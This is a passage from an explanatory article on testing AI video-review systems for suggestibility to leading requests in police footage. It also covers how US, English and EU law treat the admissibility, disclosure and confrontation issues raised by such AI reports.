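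A force could run a smaller test regularly to look for unannounced updates. If none of 50 clips produces a harmful change, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the test would catch only a large deterioration.

### How this compares with existing practice

Forensic scientists measure examiners' errors with black-box studies, in which they give examiners items with known answers and record their conclusions without analysing how they reached them. The three-condition test does the same for an AI system but adds the requester's expectation. An ordinary black-box study resembles only the neutral condition.

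Mustafa and Husain propose two readiness levels for police AI. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks the output before relying on it. At the "Verify" level, a person checks every output they use against the source. They put knife identification from photographs at the Assistive level and all body-camera review at the Verify level. They don't set a score that would move a system from one level to the other, and the levels don't take suggestibility into account. A good result on the three-condition test would not justify dropping the check against the footage, because the system would still make ordinary errors.

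British police guidance already covers much of the necessary preparation. The College of Policing requires forces to test machine-learning tools on their own data, even if others have already tested them. It also advises forces to run generative tools several times on the same material and to lock the system before a live trial. Neither the guidance nor the 20 recommendations from Ogbonna and colleagues mention leading requests. Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop included the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and covered summaries of body-worn video. Their recommendations do include using independent evaluators and presenting time-stamped points instead of a narrative.

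They recommend giving experienced officers priority access to these systems, partly because such officers know what to ask, but this could increase the risk. Experienced officers may well notice more mistakes, but they may also have firmer expectations and put them into their requests. A force could check this by testing the system with real requests from both new and experienced officers.

Forensic rules are stricter about testing before use. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers*, every routine method should be validated for its specific purpose before use on live casework. A new version of the regulator's statutory code took effect in England and Wales on October 2, 2025, according to Digital Forensics Magazine (2025). However, the code applies to defined forensic activities, and a police force might not treat an AI summary of a recording as one.

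In the United States, NIST's recent publications on AI testing are mostly general. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that would help organisations build their own tests, which could include leading requests. In Britain, Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing* reports that the new centre, PoliceAI, will have a laboratory to compare commercial and open models for police use. That laboratory would be a good place to run the three-condition test because it could keep one large set of hidden clips and retest each product after an update. Individual forces would still have to test their own cameras, settings and instructions.

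## How courts decide whether AI review of video is admissible

A party can present an AI account of a video to a court in several ways, and its choice affects how closely a judge examines the AI. The table shows the main ways in US federal courts, using as an example the claim that the man in the invented body-camera clip reached for his waistband.

| Route | What the court receives | Main federal rules |
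|---|---|---|
| Expert evidence | A video analyst's opinion that the man reached, based partly on an AI report | 702 and 703 |
| Narration | An officer's description of the clip while it plays | 701 |
| Summary or illustrative aid | A timeline with the entry "0:22, reaches for waistband" | 1006 and 107 |
| The output alone | The printed AI report, with a certificate that the system produced it | 901 and 902 |
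| Unseen | Nothing, although the report influenced a charge, a plea or a witness's preparation | None directly |

AI review of video may most often influence cases without a judge ruling on its admissibility, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and the federal evidence rules don't apply to grand juries or arrest warrants. Justice Speakers Institute notes that facial recognition matches already appear in charging documents, and that automated transcripts stand in for recordings that juries never hear. Judges also can't test a model if nobody tells them it was used, and Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that police and prosecutors have a motive to leave AI steps out of their accounts, since disclosure gives the defence something to challenge.

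### General acceptance and *Washington v. Puloka*

Some states, including Washington and New York, still use the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under this test, a party that offers evidence based on a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique.

The best-known ruling on AI and video evidence applied this test. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting that a bystander filmed on an iPhone. The blurry ten-second recording was already in evidence, but Puloka's lawyers also wanted jurors to see a version that their expert had sharpened with Topaz Video AI. According to CasebriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, Puloka claimed the video would show him trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot in self-defence.

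The defence expert was a film-maker with no forensic training. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he did not know what videos the developer had used to train the model, or whether the model used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the program had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original contained. On that figure, roughly 94% of the pixels in the new version came from the software. The program had also altered shapes and colours. Standard forensic methods for enlarging an image, by contrast, use published formulas that another analyst can repeat.

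In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version. He decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that they had not reviewed or accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. He also excluded the video under the state's rules on expert testimony and unfair prejudice. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* quotes the judge's finding that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The judge also feared a "muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). Jurors saw the original recording and convicted Puloka, who received a life sentence without parole. Resch found no published American decision approving this kind of enhancement as trial evidence.

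The reasoning in *Puloka* seems to apply to an AI report written in response to a leading request. The sentence "the subject reached for his waistband" fills a gap in the footage much as Topaz filled the gaps between pixels, and a video-language model can also take the missing detail from the wording of the request. A written report is less dangerous than an altered video because it leaves the recording unchanged, so jurors can compare the two. *Puloka* is a trial-court ruling, so other judges don't have to follow it.

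If a court applied *Frye* to the invented clip, the police force would need to show that forensic video analysts accept the model for the specific task. It would not be enough that hundreds of other forces had bought the same product. Analysts might accept a model for finding where someone speaks in a recording, but not for deciding what an unseen hand did. A weakness of the test is that a scientific community could accept a model after testing it only with neutral requests.

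### *Matter of Weber* and the changing answers

In October 2024, a New York judge hearing *Matter of Weber* tried out Microsoft Copilot, the chatbot an expert in the case had used. The case concerned a family trust that owned a property in the Bahamas. A beneficiary claimed that the trustee should have sold it years earlier, and his expert, Charles Ranson, calculated the losses and checked his figures with Copilot. According to the opinion on the New York Courts website, Ranson could not recall what he had asked Copilot, which sources it had used, or how it worked.

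The judge asked Copilot how much $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. Copilot gave a different answer on each of three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. These differ by only about 0.3%, but the judge thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that it should first go through a *Frye* hearing. He noted that New York's highest court, by contrast, had approved DNA software after a full hearing in which experts explained its formulas and the published research behind it.

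The discussion of AI did not decide the case, because the judge had already found that the trustee had done nothing wrong and that Ranson's calculations were unreliable for other reasons, such as including years before the trust owned the property. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that a special duty for AI was unnecessary because experts must already explain their methods, so those who rely on a chatbot should disclose their queries. That is right in principle, but an expert who uses the chatbot as a quick cross-check may not consider it part of the method, and a specific duty removes that excuse.

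The judge's experiment measured how consistently Copilot answered one neutral question. A video model could give the same answer on three computers and still change it when someone attaches an officer's account. To check for this, a judge would need to run the disputed clip through the model with opposite claims attached, as in the test described earlier. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable enough for court, and the reply included a sensible recommendation to check its answers with experts, but such a reply doesn't measure how reliable the model is.

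### *Daubert* and Rule 702

Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific evidence is reliable. The Court listed five factors that a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
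- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Anyone with access to a video model can test it, but no published study seems to have tested leading requests on police footage. The published research mostly covers general models, not the product, settings and instructions a police force uses. Forensic video analysts have no established standard for wording a request to a model. An AI report on the invented clip would therefore do badly on several factors, even if the model usually described clear footage well.

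Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's specialised knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflect "a reliable application" of those methods to the case. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that these requirements are more likely than not met. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to juries, as matters of how much weight to give the evidence.

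The requirement that a method be reliably applied matters most when a request is leading. Suppose a police force tested its system with neutral requests and got good results, but an officer then asked the system to confirm that a person in the video reached for something. The method may be reliable as tested, but the officer did not use it as tested. Under the amended rule, a judge who finds this should exclude an opinion that depends on the system's answer instead of leaving jurors to discount it.

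An expert could avoid much of this scrutiny by claiming to have watched the clip and reached the same conclusion independently. The judge would then need to know whether the expert watched the clip before reading the AI report. An expert who read the report first is in the same position as the FBI's second examiner in the Mayfield case, who knew the first examiner's conclusion before checking the fingerprint.

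### Whether a suggestible system has a known error rate

System B, the more suggestible of the two invented systems compared earlier, is right 90% of the time when the request is neutral, 99% when it contains a true claim and 60% when it contains a false one. Suppose the system answers only yes or no. When an officer asks it to confirm that the man reached, its error rate is 1% if he did and 40% if he did not. The judge can't choose between these two error rates without first deciding whether he reached, which is the fact in dispute.

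An average error rate doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of officers' claims are true, the average error rate is slightly lower when officers include their own accounts than when their requests are neutral, so a vendor could truthfully say that including those accounts makes the product more accurate.

The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is more useful to a court than the average error rate. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, after a neutral request and 99/40, or about 2.5, after a request to confirm a reach. The leading request makes a "yes" much weaker evidence, even though it lowers the average error rate.

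A suggestible system can have a known error rate, but only if someone has measured how often it outputs "yes" in response to the kind of request used in the case, both when the footage shows a reach and when it doesn't. The party offering the evidence can make this easier by treating the request as part of the method. If a police force always uses the same neutral wording and tests the system with it, the results apply to casework on similar footage. If officers write their own requests, each new wording is in effect a new method, and its error rate is unknown until someone tests it.

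### Narration, summaries and authentication

Parties can also offer descriptions of video without an expert. Rule 701 lets an ordinary witness give an opinion only if it comes from the witness's own perception, helps the jury and does not depend on specialised knowledge. The officer who stopped the man in the invented clip could testify to seeing him reach, but an officer who was not there could only describe the recording.

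Courts differ on how far a witness can go in describing a video. In *State v. Watson* (2023), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed investigators who had not witnessed a crime to describe a video objectively, but not to give a running commentary or their views on facts reasonably in dispute. An investigator could point out that a man's hand leaves the frame at 0:22, but could not testify that he reached for his waistband. These limits help keep out disputed interpretations, whether from the investigator or from an AI report, but they bind only New Jersey's courts.

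A witness might also simply repeat an AI's conclusion. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no evidence rule "squarely prevents" a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin considers the existing rules adequate for forgeries and for experts who use AI, but sees a gap for non-expert witnesses. A judge could still exclude such testimony under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

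Courts could also admit AI summaries of long recordings under Rule 1006, which allows a party to use a summary to prove the content of recordings that a court can't conveniently examine in full, provided the other side can see the originals. In the invented insurance example, an AI summary of nine hours of surveillance might include the claimant lifting a bag but leave out her two stops at the railing. Her lawyer would have to watch enough of the recording to find the omission. Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids such as annotated timelines. These aids are not evidence and normally stay out of the jury room, but jurors will already have read the label "reaches for waistband" before they deliberate.

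Authentication is much easier to establish than reliability. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. The recording of the stop is genuine and the AI did produce the report, but neither fact shows that the report is correct. One example in the rule, 901(b)(9), does mention showing that a system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. National Law Review warns that AI output can satisfy the rules on relevance, prejudice and authentication without a true reliability hearing.

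Most of the public debate about authentication concerns deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee that advises on the federal evidence rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims but has not proposed adopting it. The draft would not help when a leading request causes an AI to misdescribe a real recording, because it covers only fabricated ones.

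### Proposed Rule 707

The same committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule is meant to close the gap for AI evidence offered without an expert. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and produced more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

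The published version covered "machine-generated evidence". If a party offered such evidence without an expert, and it would have fallen under Rule 702 had a witness given it, it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. After the comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026. Furman's report sets out the new text, which covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and has these main provisions:

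- The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them.
- This ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof.
- The other side must get reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note would help a defendant who faced an AI report on the invented clip. It advises courts to consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. It also mentions a technician who "enters a question and prints out the answer" without knowing whether the system is reliable, but it doesn't discuss how the question's wording can change the answer. A judge could treat the request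 as one of the "inputs" the note tells courts to examine, though a sentence about leading requests would be clearer.

Draft Rule 707 leaves a larger gap for video. It applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, and describing a video often requires no expertise. A prosecutor could argue that the rule doesn't apply because anyone can watch a man's hand. The defence could reply that a model doesn't perceive a clip as an ordinary witness does, and that interpreting dark, blurred footage takes a specialist. The draft doesn't settle this, so it might not cover the plain factual sentences that a leading request is most likely to distort.

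The main argument for the rule is that, without it, a party can avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". Roth also suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions", which would describe a list of times less well than the claim that the man reached.

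According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle complex computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The revised draft partly answers this objection by normally requiring an expert.

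The committee heard conflicting accounts of whether parties already offer generative AI conclusions without an expert. In a hearing packet published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which a party had tried to do so. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. A search of published decisions would miss most cases that end in a plea, and the rule would not apply to them because it covers only evidence at trial.

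As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft and to consult technology experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. New federal rules normally take effect on December 1, so the earliest date for a revived rule would be December 2029.

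No published decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ruled on whether a video-language model's description of a recording is admissible. Until one does, *Puloka* and *Weber* are the closest guides, although *Puloka* concerned altered images and *Weber* concerned a financial calculation.

### What the other side can obtain

A defence lawyer who receives only the final AI report can't tell whether the model described the clip or repeated the officer's account. Resch advises defence lawyers who face enhanced video to ask for the software version, the settings, the logs and any other attempts, and to ask why the prosecution chose this output over the others. The same questions apply to a written AI report. Under the constitutional rule from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence that could affect the outcome, including evidence that only the police have. If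 five runs on the invented clip returned "cannot be determined" and one returned "yes", the five inconclusive results are favourable to the defence. Federal criminal procedure rules also cover the results of scientific tests, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer counts as one.

These duties are of little use if the officer has deleted the conversation with the AI. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. An officer who closes a chat window out of habit probably hasn't acted in bad faith. State laws such as California's require police to keep the first AI draft of a report, but not the prompts used to produce it.

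Rule 612 lets the other side see a document that a witness used to refresh their memory while testifying. If the witness used the AI report this way before taking the stand, the judge decides whether the other side can see it. A lawyer who sees the report could then ask the officer whether "reached for his waistband" came from memory or from the AI.

Lawyers' own prompts are harder to get. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case, a federal judge in California treated ChatGPT prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers as protected work product because they revealed how the lawyers were thinking. The plaintiffs had to disclose the prompts behind the outputs in their complaint, but not their unsuccessful tests. Lawyers need to explore weak points in a case privately, but the same protection could let a lawyer run a clip through an AI model twenty times and give an expert only the one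 useful answer. In federal civil cases, an expert must disclose the facts or data considered in forming an opinion, so a court could order the release of any runs the expert saw, but runs that only the lawyer saw might stay hidden.

People with disability insurance through an employer may have a stronger right. Federal benefit rules entitle a claimant to the documents an insurer generated while deciding the claim, even if it didn't rely on them. On a natural reading, that includes the insurer's request to the AI and the results of any runs it didn't use, if it kept them.

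Discarded runs are also useful at trial. The committee's draft note acknowledges that a lawyer can't cross-examine a model, but suggests that an opponent might challenge AI output by showing "prior inconsistencies". Five answers of "cannot be determined" would be a good example. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

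### Confronting the person behind the answer

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this right to a forensic expert who had told jurors about another analyst's test results. The Court held that the prosecution can't have an expert support an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements to jurors if the analyst made those statements for use as evidence. Furman reports that most lower courts to consider the question have gone further and barred experts from relying on such statements at all, although Rule 703 appears to allow it.

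A model is not a person, so courts may decide that it can't be a witness. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person made the statement. But the court added that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay.

That distinction applies to the invented clip. If the model reports from the frames alone that a hand disappears at 0:22, the statement resembles the automatic marker. If an officer's request says that the man reached for his waistband and the model repeats it, the statement resembles the label that someone typed, and the defendant would have good grounds to demand to question the officer. This argument is untested for AI video reports, and it depends on the defence having the request.

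In many trials the officer testifies, which satisfies the right to confrontation. But jurors could still count the officer's account twice unless a lawyer can show them that the AI report was based on it.

### England and Wales

English courts admit expert evidence if it gives the jury information beyond ordinary experience and has a sufficiently reliable basis. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires experts to be objective and unbiased, and their duty to the court overrides any obligation to the people who pay them. Experts must state in their reports any facts they were given that matter to their opinion. If an analyst gave a model the officer's incident report before asking about the waistband, the analyst should therefore disclose that in their own report. The accompanying practice directions list factors a court can consider, including the quality of the data, the validity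 of the method and its margin of uncertainty.

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may offer the most direct answer to a leading request. It covers statements made "otherwise than by a person" that depend for their accuracy on information from a person. A criminal court can't admit such a statement as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If an AI report of a reach depends on the officer's account, the prosecution would have to prove that the account was right before using the report to support it, and the report would then add nothing. Parliament passed the section long before video-language models existed, and no published judgment seems to have applied it to one. The prosecution could also argue that the model relied on the frames and would have given the same answer without the account. Running the clip again with a neutral request would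 test that argument.

English courts also let a police officer identify someone from a recording if the officer has gained special knowledge by studying it at length. In *R v Clare and Peach* (1995), the officer had watched footage of football violence many times, often in slow motion. An officer who has only read an AI summary does not have this knowledge. If AI review leads officers to spend less time watching recordings, fewer will qualify to give this evidence.

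Prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the accused, and investigators must keep relevant material. This would often include AI runs whose results are unfavourable to the prosecution. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code adds requirements for validation and avoiding bias. Breaching the code doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, but the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 allows a court to take the breach into account. The code's requirements don't apply if AI review of a recording falls outside the forensic activities it covers.

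### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and leaves admissibility to national courts. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution, and those that help a judge research and interpret facts. A police tool that assessed whether a video supported an officer's statement would probably be high-risk, but one that only found the relevant seconds of footage might fall under an exemption for preparatory tasks.

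Private parties have fewer obligations. The list does not include tools that defence lawyers use to prepare a case. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not the review of claim video.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to manage risks, state how accurate the system is and build in automatic logs. Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. The logs could give a defence lawyer evidence of how police used a system, if they include the text of each request and national law lets the lawyer see them. The Act does not expressly require developers to test whether a leading request changes the system's answer, although this would be a natural part of managing its risks.

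As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses described here. Anyone relying on them in a case should check the amended text for the date in force.
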